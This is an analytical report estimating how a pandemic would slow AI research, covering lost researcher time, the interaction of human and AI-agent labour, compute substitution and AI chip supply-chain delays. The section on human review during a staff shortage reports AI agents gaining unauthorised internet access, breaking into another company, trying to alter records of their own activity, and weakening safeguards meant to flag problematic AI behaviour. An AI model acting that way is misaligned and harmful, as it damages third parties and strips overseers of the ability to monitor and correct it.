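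New AI models kept appearing during the Covid-19 pandemic, with no obvious gap. OpenAI released GPT-3 only about two months after the first lockdowns in the West, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. Models from 2021 are a better test of whether the pandemic slowed research. That year OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Codex, which writes computer code. In December DeepMind published Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3.

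Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues warned about. They rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to 9,500 in 2020, then fell to 9,100 in 2021 before growth resumed in 2022. This would fit with researchers writing up old work in spring 2020 and having started less new work by spring 2021. But submissions also depend on conference rules and competition between conferences, so these figures are weak evidence at most.

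Growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, may have slowed too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 had nearly two years earlier. That is growth of about three times a year, compared with a long-run rate of four to five times a year for leading models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, which brings average growth since GPT-3 back to the long-run rate. The slower period could reflect a pandemic delay or chance, since the trend depends on a handful of models.

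None of this evidence can reveal a moderate loss. Suppose AI companies lost 10% of a year's human research to the pandemic, or about five weeks of work. Companies bring forward or postpone releases by more than that for many other reasons, and nobody can observe what 2021 would have been like without the pandemic. Extra investment and demand for online services may also have made up for some of the lost work, in which case the record shows only the net effect. The record does rule out a very large loss, because the following two years would have looked different if AI researchers had achieved half as much as usual in 2020.

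### Deaths, long illness and closed borders

COVID-19 provides little evidence about the most permanent kind of loss, the death of researchers. At a company with 2,000 researchers, about two would die in the COVID-like scenario and more than 20 in the 1918-like scenario, where about 1.2% of young adults die.

The danger is greatest where a few people hold knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose ten people know how to keep a company's largest training run going. If each has a 1.2% risk of dying, there is an 11% chance of losing at least one. If each has a 2% risk, as in the essential-services scenario, the chance is 18%.

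When a researcher dies, their collaborators tend to produce less too. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The scientists' co-authors went on to publish 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell found a larger effect among American inventors. Eight years after an inventor died, their co-inventors were producing about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. If a researcher who dies has five equally productive close collaborators, and each loses 10% of their output, the total loss is 50% larger than the loss of the researcher's own work.

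A field as a whole may still recover, or even benefit, after a leading researcher dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the deaths of 452 leading life scientists. Collaborators published less in the affected areas, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have avoided these areas while the leading scientist was alive. This offers little reassurance about AI progress, because the newcomers took years to make a difference, and an outsider can't take over a project that a company has kept secret.

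Experienced people may be harder to spare when everyone works from home. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, a study of a fully remote Japanese company, found that employees produced more when their teammates had been there longer, and that newer staff gained most. Highly productive teammates had no such effect. Experienced staff probably help because they know whom to ask, which a newcomer in an office can find out by looking around.

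In a COVID-like pandemic, long illness could reduce research work more than deaths would. In March 2023, about 2.9% of people in Britain reported symptoms of long COVID to the Office for National Statistics, and about a fifth of those said the symptoms limited their daily activities a lot. Fatigue and trouble concentrating are common symptoms, and either would make research difficult. If 3% of a company's researchers lost a third of their output, the company would lose about 1% of its research output. A different virus could cause lasting illness in far more people or in hardly any.

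Closed borders affect the growth of the research workforce more than its existing staff. New enrolments of foreign students at American universities fell by nearly half in the 2020–21 academic year, but rebounded strongly the year after. In June 2020, the American government suspended entry on several kinds of work visa. AI companies rely on both foreign students and work visas, as many leading researchers in the United States took their first degrees abroad.

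Suppose a company plans to expand its research staff by 40% in a year, a third of the recruits live abroad, and half of those can't start remotely. By the end of the year, the shortfall would be about 7% of its original staff, and it would average about 3% over the year. The loss of research would be a little smaller, because recruits take time to become useful. The company might also hire people at home whom it would otherwise have turned down.

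### Patents during the 1918 pandemic

Evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic is one reason not to make these estimates too high. Enrico Berkes and colleagues, in *Lockdowns and Innovation* (2020), examined patents from American cities, some of which closed schools, theatres and churches for much longer than others. Although the closures kept people apart, inventors in the cities with longer closures patented no less during the pandemic than inventors elsewhere, and more afterwards. Berkes and colleagues suggest that the closures may have protected other things that invention depends on, possibly including the inventors themselves.

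The finding is about closures, not influenza, because a comparison between cities can't detect a loss they all shared, and every large American city had a severe epidemic in the autumn of 1918. The closures also lasted only weeks or a few months, far less than many in 2020, and patents measure inventions that were often begun long before. Even so, the finding is evidence against the idea that a few months of separation does lasting harm to research. It also suggests that an AI company that sends its researchers home early could lose less work than one that waits.

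### A range for each scenario

To combine these losses, let *a* be the share of working time that researchers lose over a year, *b* the fall in output per remaining hour, and *c* the loss from deaths, long illness and missing recruits. The share of human research output lost is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

Multiplying the terms avoids counting the same hour twice, since an hour lost to illness can't also be lost to an unproductive video call. Each cell in the table gives a low, middle and high value. The totals are rounded to the nearest five points because the inputs aren't precise enough for finer rounding.

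| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time lost (*a*) | 4%, 6%, 9% | 7%, 11%, 16% | 18%, 25%, 32% |
| Fall in output per hour (*b*) | 0%, 3%, 8% | 2%, 5%, 10% | 2%, 5%, 10% |
| Deaths, long illness, missing recruits (*c*) | 0%, 1%, 4% | 1%, 3%, 6% | 2%, 4%, 8% |
| **Human research output lost in the first year** | **5%, 10%, 20%** | **10%, 20%, 30%** | **20%, 30%, 45%** |

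In the **COVID-like** case, the working time lost ranges from the scaled figure for computer scientists to the average for all scientists. The high value for the loss of output per hour is the bottom of the range at HCL. The top of that range, 19%, would be wrong here because it partly reflects people working longer to finish the same tasks. Most of the high value for *c* comes from missing recruits.

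**1918-like.** The high value for working time assumes that working from home doesn't reduce researchers' absence during the waves, so their absence rate is 25%, the same as technicians'. The low value assumes that working from home cuts it to 10%. Between the waves, researchers lose time at the COVID-like rate. The increase in *b* is a judgement, made because people who are grieving, or whose colleagues drop out without warning, probably get less done in an hour.

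**Essential-services.** With power and internet unreliable, researchers lose between 60% and all of their working time for three months, then lose time at the COVID-like rate for the rest of the year. A company that houses a small team at a site with its own generators could keep the initial loss below 60%, but only for the work that team can do.

The losses also last for different lengths of time. In the COVID-like scenario, nearly all of the loss in output ends when schools and offices reopen. After a 1918-like pandemic, a company would still be without the people who died. Those it had not replaced would be absent for all of the second year, compared with only part of the first.

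## Adjusting for research done by AI

In 2020, people did nearly all AI research, so a company whose researchers got 10% less done lost about 10% of its research labour. In late 2026, AI agents write most of the code, run many of the experiments and finish some research tasks without help. Agents don't catch influenza, and they can keep working through a lockdown if their data centre has power. But people still have to direct them and check their work, so one researcher's absence can now delay far more than their own tasks. A 2020 figure could therefore be too high or too low for a company that uses agents, depending mainly on how much of the work still needs a person.

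### What AI companies measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

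These percentages cover only the work that researchers assigned to agents, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign. If they began to delegate harder problems, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more useful for a pandemic estimate than one limited to delegated tasks because it covers work in general. But people still supervise that 26%, so some of it would stop if they were ill. Anthropic also reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, a much higher figure because writing code is only one part of research.

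The amount of agent activity is a poor guide to how much people matter. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). But an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*).

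### Combining human and AI labour

A standard equation from economics shows how these two kinds of labour interact:

R = [sH^p + (1 − s)A^p]^(1/p)

Here H is human labour, A is AI labour and R is the research labour they supply together. The weight *s* represents the tasks that only people can do, and *p* sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. When *p* is 1, enough AI labour can make up for any loss of people. When *p* is below zero, the two are complements, so a shortage of either limits R. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*), which is below 1 for complements.

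With *p* = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the equation becomes

1/R = s/H + (1 − s)/A.

When people do one part of a project and agents do the other, the project's length is the sum of the two times. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for each part. If agents become ten times faster, their part takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days. If 30% of the human labour is then lost, the human part grows from 5 days to 7.1 and the project takes 7.6, so the company completes about 28% fewer projects in a year. Before the agents sped up, the same loss of labour would have lengthened the project from 10 days to 12.1, and the company would have completed only about 18% fewer projects.

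| Weight on human-only tasks (*s*) | AI labour (*A*) | Research labour with all staff | With 30% less human labour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 | 4.29 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.17 | 8.83 | 4% |

Plentiful AI labour therefore increases the share of research lost to absences at first, because people do the slowest part of the work. The loss shrinks only when very few tasks need people. Even with a weight of 0.1, it is as large as it was before the agents sped up. However, the loss is relative to a faster pace. In the second row, a company missing 30% of its human labour still does 31% more research than it did with a full staff and slower agents.

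Extra agents would hardly help a company in the second row. Doubling A from 10 to 20 would only reduce the loss from 28% to 26%. Giving agents about a third of the tasks reserved for people would help much more. It would cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.34 and almost eliminate the loss.

The results also depend on *p*, which nobody has measured well for people and agents. As *p* approaches zero, the loss with *s* = 0.5 is about 16%, however much AI labour there is. If *p* is very negative, the loss approaches the full 30%. AI labour could fall too if the power fails or customers stuck at home take up inference capacity. If H and A both fall by 30%, R falls by 30% whatever the values of *s* and *p*.

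### Values for late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. By that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast.

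The second row of the table gives the same speed-up, with a loss of 28%. Other combinations also give this speed-up. One is *s* = 0.33 with agents only three times as fast as people, where a 30% loss of human labour causes a loss of about 20%. No plausible combination that fits METR's estimate gives a loss as low as 4%.

METR's estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pace of progress is also an imperfect measure of research labour, which must have grown more than 1.8-fold if extra effort brings diminishing returns.

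*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the equation. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, AI can do a certain share of them, and the company moves people and computing power to wherever they add most. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61. If Anthropic's 26% is the automated share and AI labour is ten times human labour, the model gives about twice as much research as the staff could do alone, which is close to METR's estimate. Losing 30% of human labour then reduces research by 29%. The match with METR's estimate is partly luck, because Anthropic did not design its measure for this model and the tenfold figure is an assumption.

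The two equations' results differ more when AI can do most tasks. With 90% of tasks automated and the same amount of AI labour, Tadepalli's model gives a loss of about 4%, compared with 18% in the table. In that model, people freed from the automated tasks all move to the remaining 10%, so those tasks have plenty of staff before the pandemic begins. Such moves are realistic for some jobs. OpenAI reports that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers, because agents were solving the problems, and worked on other improvements instead. But a programmer can't quickly become a security specialist, so the true loss at 90% automation is probably between 4% and 18%.

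If a pandemic starts within the next year, most of the loss of human research would probably carry over to total research. In the middle 1918-like case, the 20% loss of human research would reduce total research by roughly 13% to 19%. That range could soon be out of date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by the middle of that year. People might be the main constraint on research when a two-year pandemic begins but hardly matter by the time it ends, so each year needs its own value of *s*.

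### Work that still needs people

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the development of a leading model into engineering and research. Agents have taken over the most in engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Between January and August 2026, agents' output grew in every category of research work that OpenAI tracks, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of that output.

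Choosing a research direction can wait a few days when there is a backlog of good ideas. If researchers are absent for longer, agents may use weeks of computing time on a question that an experienced researcher would have dropped. AI may soon take over this task. Chan and colleagues point to studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would work.

Approving a large training run is quick, but it may depend on a few senior people. A run can occupy much of a company's computing power for months, so a deputy who has never approved one may prefer to wait. Companies can avoid this delay with little effort by naming deputies in advance and letting them practise.

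Safety review takes far more hours, because someone has to read test results, investigate odd behaviour and decide whether a system is fit to use. Security teams are small and specialised, and some of their members may count as on-site workers, as repair technicians do. An unrepaired fault in a data centre leaves the agents with less computing power, which reduces A as well as H.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. A count of the people who can do each of these tasks will therefore become more useful than a company-wide absence rate.

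### Human review during a staff shortage

If 30% of a company's reviewers are absent and its agents keep working at the same rate, each remaining reviewer has 43% more to check. The company can slow the agents down, let unreviewed work build up, or check less. Checking less is tempting because it lowers *s*, and in the worked example lowering *s* recovered far more research than adding agents.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, when there was no pandemic, show what reviewers might miss. In July, about 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic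 AI behaviour.

AI systems could take over some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to spot problems. Illness would worsen this loss of expertise if the most experienced reviewers were absent and newer staff had to stand in for them.

These judgements are difficult even with a full staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

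Looser review could also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, or about 4% of a year. If looser review raised the chance of a similar pause by ten percentage points, the expected delay would be about 0.4% of a year, and only for the research affected. That is far smaller than a 28% loss of research, so a company that cared only about speed would probably loosen its review. The harm that unsupervised agents might do is a stronger reason not to loosen it.

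An estimate should therefore include two versions. In one, the company keeps its review rules and *s* stays the same. In the other, the company relaxes them and *s* falls, which shortens the delay but makes the takeoff more dangerous.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

If a pandemic kept people at home but the power stayed on, a company would have fewer researchers and the same number of chips. How much this matters depends on whether computing power can replace labour. For instance, a company without the staff to pick out the best ideas might test all of them.

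Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, and companies respond by using much more of it per employee, then it replaces labour easily. In their first model,

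ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity. They found σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

The second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest AI models, instead of raw computing power. This number is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's latest models, multiplied by a factor for how well smaller tests predict larger ones. Training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable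 from zero, which would mean that experiments and staff can't replace each other at all.

The difference between the models held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. With only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage figures, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. The first model's estimate is less stable. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. An estimate of 0.89 would make the inputs weak complements.

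Neither model is clearly right. If raw computing power were the correct measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the elasticity, yet doing so changed it completely. But the second model has worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, the quantity the model is about, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

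The two results have very different consequences in a pandemic. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight, and 30% of all research labour disappears.

- **Substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.** Research output falls by about 15%. The company could make up the whole loss by increasing its research compute by about 34%, perhaps by taking capacity from customers.
- **Complements, with an elasticity near zero.** Extra computing power can't replace the missing labour. If the company had just enough people and agents to keep its chips busy with useful experiments, output falls by the full 30%. If it already had more good ideas than it could test, it loses little until the backlog runs out.

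The labour in this calculation includes work done by AI agents, so a forecaster should first use the earlier equation to find the loss of combined human and AI labour. A 30% loss of human labour would reduce research labour by 30% only in the worst case.

Research from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and inference for research. They found no public data on spending on inference for research. Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, so its elasticity of 0.61 applies to different research tasks and can't replace either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

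Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their agents, EconoTimes reported. They apparently think that losing 30% of their compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of their colleagues. These are guesses about an unfamiliar situation, but they suggest that losing a given percentage of chips would do more damage than losing the same percentage of people.

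Chips would probably stay busy during a pandemic, but that would not prove that research was unharmed. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Its staff were at work and could quickly find other uses for the chips, though presumably less valuable ones. With many researchers ill, a company might fill its data centres with whatever experiments agents can run unsupervised, while its most important projects wait for people to return.

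## Estimating delays to AI chips

A pandemic mainly threatens the supply of new AI chips, since chips already installed keep working. A company that loses a shipment has to wait for factories to make more. We therefore need to estimate the share of a year's planned chip deliveries, measured in computing power, that would arrive late or never.

COVID-19 is a confusing guide to chip delays because chipmakers sold more chips in 2021 than in any year before, despite a severe shortage. Estimating the delay from a pandemic requires separating lost production from the extra demand that the pandemic creates.

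### From wafer to rack

A leading processor spends three months or more in the fab, where it goes through over a thousand steps. Meanwhile, memory makers stack thin memory chips into high-bandwidth memory. After the processor and memory are packaged together, a testing company checks each unit, often by running it hot for hours to expose weak ones (burn-in). Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the accelerators in racks, and racks built in Asia mostly travel to American customers by air. The whole process takes around six months, so if a fab closes in March, deliveries to data centres might not fall until September.

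At each stage, a forecaster needs four numbers:

1. **On-site staff.** How many people does each shift need, and how many of them have no substitute?
2. **Stock on hand.** For how many days could the next stage keep working without new deliveries?
3. **Alternative suppliers.** What share of the lost output could other plants make in time?
4. **Restart time.** How much more output does the plant lose between reopening and returning to normal?

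For a single closure, the days of output that the next stage loses are

(*c* + *r*)(1 − *q*) − *b*, or zero if the result is negative.

Here *c* is the length of the closure, *r* is the output lost during the restart and *b* is the buyer's stock, all in days, and *q* is the share of the lost output that other suppliers can replace. A partial closure counts in proportion, so 20 days at half output gives *c* = 10. Suppose a plant closes for 14 days, loses another 7 days of output while restarting, and other suppliers can replace none of its output. A buyer with 40 days of stock loses nothing, and a buyer with 5 days loses 16 days.

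The entries below are judgements about accelerators in late 2026.

| Stage | Need for on-site staff | Stock | Alternative suppliers | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Low, apart from equipment engineers | Weeks | Almost none | Days after an orderly stop, months after a power failure |
| High-bandwidth memory | Low in the fab, higher in stacking | Days to weeks | Three makers, all full | As for fabs |
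| Advanced packaging | Moderate | Days to weeks | Few | Days to weeks |
| Testing | High | Days | Few with the right machines | Days |
| Server assembly | High | Days to weeks | Several, in different countries | Days |
| Air freight | Moderate | None | Many carriers | Days |

Losses at different stages overlap when they happen at the same time. If packaging loses 15% of its output in a month and testing loses 10% in the same month, deliveries fall by about 15%, because the testers have fewer chips to test. But if the outbreak reaches South Korea's memory plants in February and Taiwan's packaging plants in April, and there is little stock between them, deliveries fall twice.

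### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The shortage began in spring 2020, when carmakers expected a long slump and told their suppliers to cancel chip orders. Chipmakers sold the freed capacity to makers of computers and games consoles, which people stuck at home were buying in large numbers. Computer sales in the last quarter of 2020 were 26% higher than a year earlier. Car sales recovered sooner than the carmakers had expected, and by then other customers had booked the fabs' capacity.

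The best evidence on what followed is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022), which drew on more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. Between 2019 and 2021, the median buyer's stock of chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than 5, and median demand rose by as much as 17%. Fabs had run at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, which is very high for machines that need regular maintenance. Respondents named fab capacity as the main bottleneck, followed by materials and by packaging and testing.

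The stock and demand figures cover only the chips that buyers found hardest to get. The U.S. Department of Commerce left out that qualification in its press release *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, which argued for $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking. The scarcest chips were mostly old designs, such as the simple processors in cars and the analog chips that manage power. The survey is therefore good evidence of how quickly stocks can disappear, but weak evidence about stocks of leading processors.

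The size of a shortage is a poor measure of how much production was lost. Suppose demand rises from 100 to 117, and fabs raise their output to 108 but would have reached 110 if nobody had fallen ill. Buyers are short by 9, but the pandemic reduced output by only 2, so a forecaster who treated the whole shortage as lost production would overstate the loss more than fourfold. The actual loss at fabs was probably small too, because they ran at over 90% of capacity for a year and a half, which plants missing many workers rarely do.

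Buyers then made the shortage worse by ordering more than they needed. Some of the extra orders were a result of longer lead times. Between February 2020 and April 2021, the lead time for chips from Broadcom, an American supplier, rose from 12.2 weeks to 22.2. A customer that uses 100 chips a week would have to raise its outstanding orders from about 1,220 chips to 2,220, though it uses no more than before. Other buyers ordered the same part from two suppliers, or built up stocks out of caution. When demand for computers and phones fell in 2022, many customers had more chips than they could use, and memory makers cut production.

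With stocks so low, local disruptions affected supply around the world. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to three chip plants in Texas, which set back their supply by several months. A month later, a fire damaged a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a large maker of chips for cars, and the company expected to need at least 100 days to return to normal. Neither event was related to the virus, but buyers might have covered part of the loss from stock if the same events had happened in 2019.

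Component shortages also held back server production. In June 2021, Wistron's revenue was 9% lower than a year earlier and Inventec's was 23% lower, and both companies blamed component shortages (Taipei Times, 2021). Wistron said that its orders far exceeded what it could make. Both companies build laptops as well as servers. The shortage did not affect all manufacturers equally, since their larger rival Quanta increased its revenue by 15% in the first half of the year. TSMC (2021) reported that its July revenue was 16.1% below June's, which implies June revenue of about NT$148 billion, a fifth above its monthly average for the first half. The world's most advanced fabs were therefore selling more than usual while some server makers could not finish their machines. AI racks also need many cheap power chips and can't ship without them.

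Freight was also slow. The Taiwanese testing company King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) wrote in its annual report for 2021 that port congestion and material shortages kept delaying deliveries in the first half of the year, so customers rushed to reserve capacity. Port congestion affects accelerators less because they are valuable enough to ship by air. An Nvidia rack of 72 accelerators weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs roughly $3 million, or over $2,000 per kilogram. Even at $15 per kilogram, about the worst air freight rate of the pandemic years, transport would add less than 1% to the price. A shortage of aircraft is a greater risk than the cost. Passenger planes normally carry about half of all air cargo, and airlines grounded most of them in spring 2020. Accelerators would probably get priority over clothes and toys for the remaining space, but not over medical supplies.

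### An outbreak at a chip-testing company

The most detailed case of an outbreak at a company in the AI supply chain is from King Yuan, one of the largest chip testers in the world. Nvidia was already a customer in 2021. That spring, Taiwan had its first large outbreak after more than a year with few cases. By early June the virus had reached the dormitories of King Yuan's foreign workers, according to Taipei Times' *King Yuan to test all staff after workers confirmed positive* (2021).

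King Yuan closed its plants on the evening of 4 June for two days of disinfection. It expected the closure to reduce its June output and revenue by 4% to 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Chip Packaging Hub Halts Production After COVID-19 Outbreak*. Taiwan CDC, the government's disease control agency, then ordered all foreign workers at the affected electronics companies to stop work and isolate. King Yuan had tested its 7,106 employees and found 195 cases by 6 June, Taiwan News reported. That was less than 3% of the staff, but the order kept about 2,100 people, or 30%, from working for 14 days.

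The company now forecast that its June output and revenue would fall by 30% to 35%, according to Taipei Times. If 30% of the staff were absent for 14 days out of 30, the company lost 14% of the month's labour. The two-day stop added another 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on whether it overlapped with the quarantine, for a total of about 20%. The forecast loss of output was therefore 1.5 to 1.75 times the loss of labour.

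The most likely explanation is that the absent workers worked mainly on the production lines. *COVID temporarily shuts down Taiwanese chip tester in latest disruption* (Ellis and Wang, 2021) reported that the quarantined workers included factory floor staff and that King Yuan brought in temporary local workers. If 4,500 of the 7,106 employees ran production, the quarantine removed 47% of them and cut the month's production labour by about 25%. Slower replacements could account for the rest. The company may also have been cautious because it had just had to abandon a forecast of 4% to 6%.

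King Yuan's results for the year help show how lasting the damage was. Its revenue was 8.87% higher than a year earlier for January to May, and 16.6% higher for the whole year. If its 2020 revenue was spread evenly over the months, revenue from June to December grew by about 22%, including the bad June. Higher prices explain part of that growth, and annual figures don't show how far output fell in June. But a fall of a third from May's revenue of NT$2.86 billion would have cost about NT$0.95 billion, less than 3% of the year's revenue, and King Yuan had said it would speed up production afterwards to make up the loss.

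Its customers also seem to have coped. MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips, did not change its financial guidance during the stoppage, and the outbreaks at the local chip companies were under control by 17 June, according to *News tagged King Yuan*, a list of headlines from the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes.

### Are packaging and testing more vulnerable than fabs?

King Yuan's experience suggests that packaging and testing are the weak point, because they need more people. In 2021, TSMC had about 65,000 employees and revenue of NT$1.59 trillion, or NT$24 million per employee. King Yuan earned less than NT$5 million per employee, so it needed about five times as many people for the same revenue. Modern fabs need fewer people partly because overhead rails carry the wafers between machines and engineers can watch much of the process from a control room.

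Fabs also have a good record of staying open. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) kept its fab in Wuhan running throughout the city's lockdown in early 2020, with official permission and staff living on site or nearby. For June 2021, during Taiwan's outbreak, the chipmaker UMC (2021) reported revenue 18.9% higher than a year before, and the memory chipmaker Winbond (2021) reported revenue 6.3% higher than in May. Higher prices can raise revenue, but it would have been unlikely to rise that month if the fabs had lost a large part of their output.

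Malaysia, which handles about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, fared worse. In mid-2021 its government limited many electronics plants to 60% of their staff. Outbreaks then closed several plants for days or weeks, including one owned by STMicroelectronics, which supplies carmakers. In August, Ford stopped a truck factory in Kansas City for a week because it lacked a part from Malaysia.

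But labour-heavy plants did not always stop. ChipMOS (2021), another Taiwanese packaging and testing company, had record revenue in June 2021, 32.3% higher than a year earlier. DigiTimes reported that Greatek, a packaging company near King Yuan, also had infected workers but considered a suspension unlikely, and that the network equipment maker Accton kept operating normally with 12 confirmed cases. So King Yuan's loss depended on crowded dormitories and an order that covered a whole group of workers, as well as on how much labour testing needs.

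Some lockdowns do disrupt fabs. The Chinese city of Xi'an confined its 13 million people to their homes from late December 2021 until late January. Samsung had to cut back operations at its fab there, which made about 40% of the company's flash memory. Micron, which packages and tests memory chips in the same city, had too few staff on site and warned customers of delays. Both companies shifted some work to other plants, and the disruptions lasted about a month.

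A fab that stops suddenly takes much longer to recover than a testing plant. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at the flash memory fabs that Toshiba Memory and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan, spoiled wafers in production and damaged equipment. Western Digital alone lost about six exabytes of memory, roughly half a quarter's supply, and the site took about a month to return to normal. A testing line that loses power can restart as soon as its staff and machines are ready, and most of the waiting chips survive.

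Packaging and testing plants will probably stop more often than fabs during a pandemic, but a fab stoppage would probably have worse consequences. Forecasters should focus most on packaging and testing in the COVID-like and 1918-like scenarios, and on fabs in the essential-services scenario, where power is unreliable.

### The supply chain in late 2026

The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the car chip supply chain was in 2020. Most of the processors and advanced packaging come from Taiwan, and most of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. TSMC's fabs in Arizona also produce AI processors, but they help little if the wafers have to cross the Pacific for packaging. A severe wave of infections in either Taiwan or South Korea could restrict the world's supply of AI chips.

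Memory and packaging both have little spare capacity. The IEA forecasts a memory shortage until at least the end of 2027, which may be optimistic. The chairman of SK Group, which owns SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that the shortage could last until 2030 and that wafer supply was about 20% below demand. Few buyers probably have 40 days of memory in stock. Packaging is also becoming more complicated. Taipei Times reported that TSMC plans to begin producing co-packaged optics by the end of 2026, which put light-based data links in the same package as the processor.

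Memory for AI accelerators, phones and computers starts on similar wafers, and memory makers earn more from accelerator memory. If a pandemic cut wafer output by 10%, they could protect AI customers by selling less memory to everyone else, as they already do. This gives AI companies a reserve that carmakers lacked, but only at production stages that AI chips share with other products. AI chips already use almost all of the capacity for advanced packaging and memory stacking, and manufacturers can't convert a phone packaging line to advanced packaging in a few weeks.

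AI buyers are also less likely to repeat the carmakers' mistake. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have placed open-ended orders with memory makers, and some suppliers demand payment in advance, which makes cancellation expensive. Over-ordering is the greater risk, because if lead times lengthened in a pandemic, AI companies would have the money and the motive to order more than they could install. Smaller labs would then wait longest.

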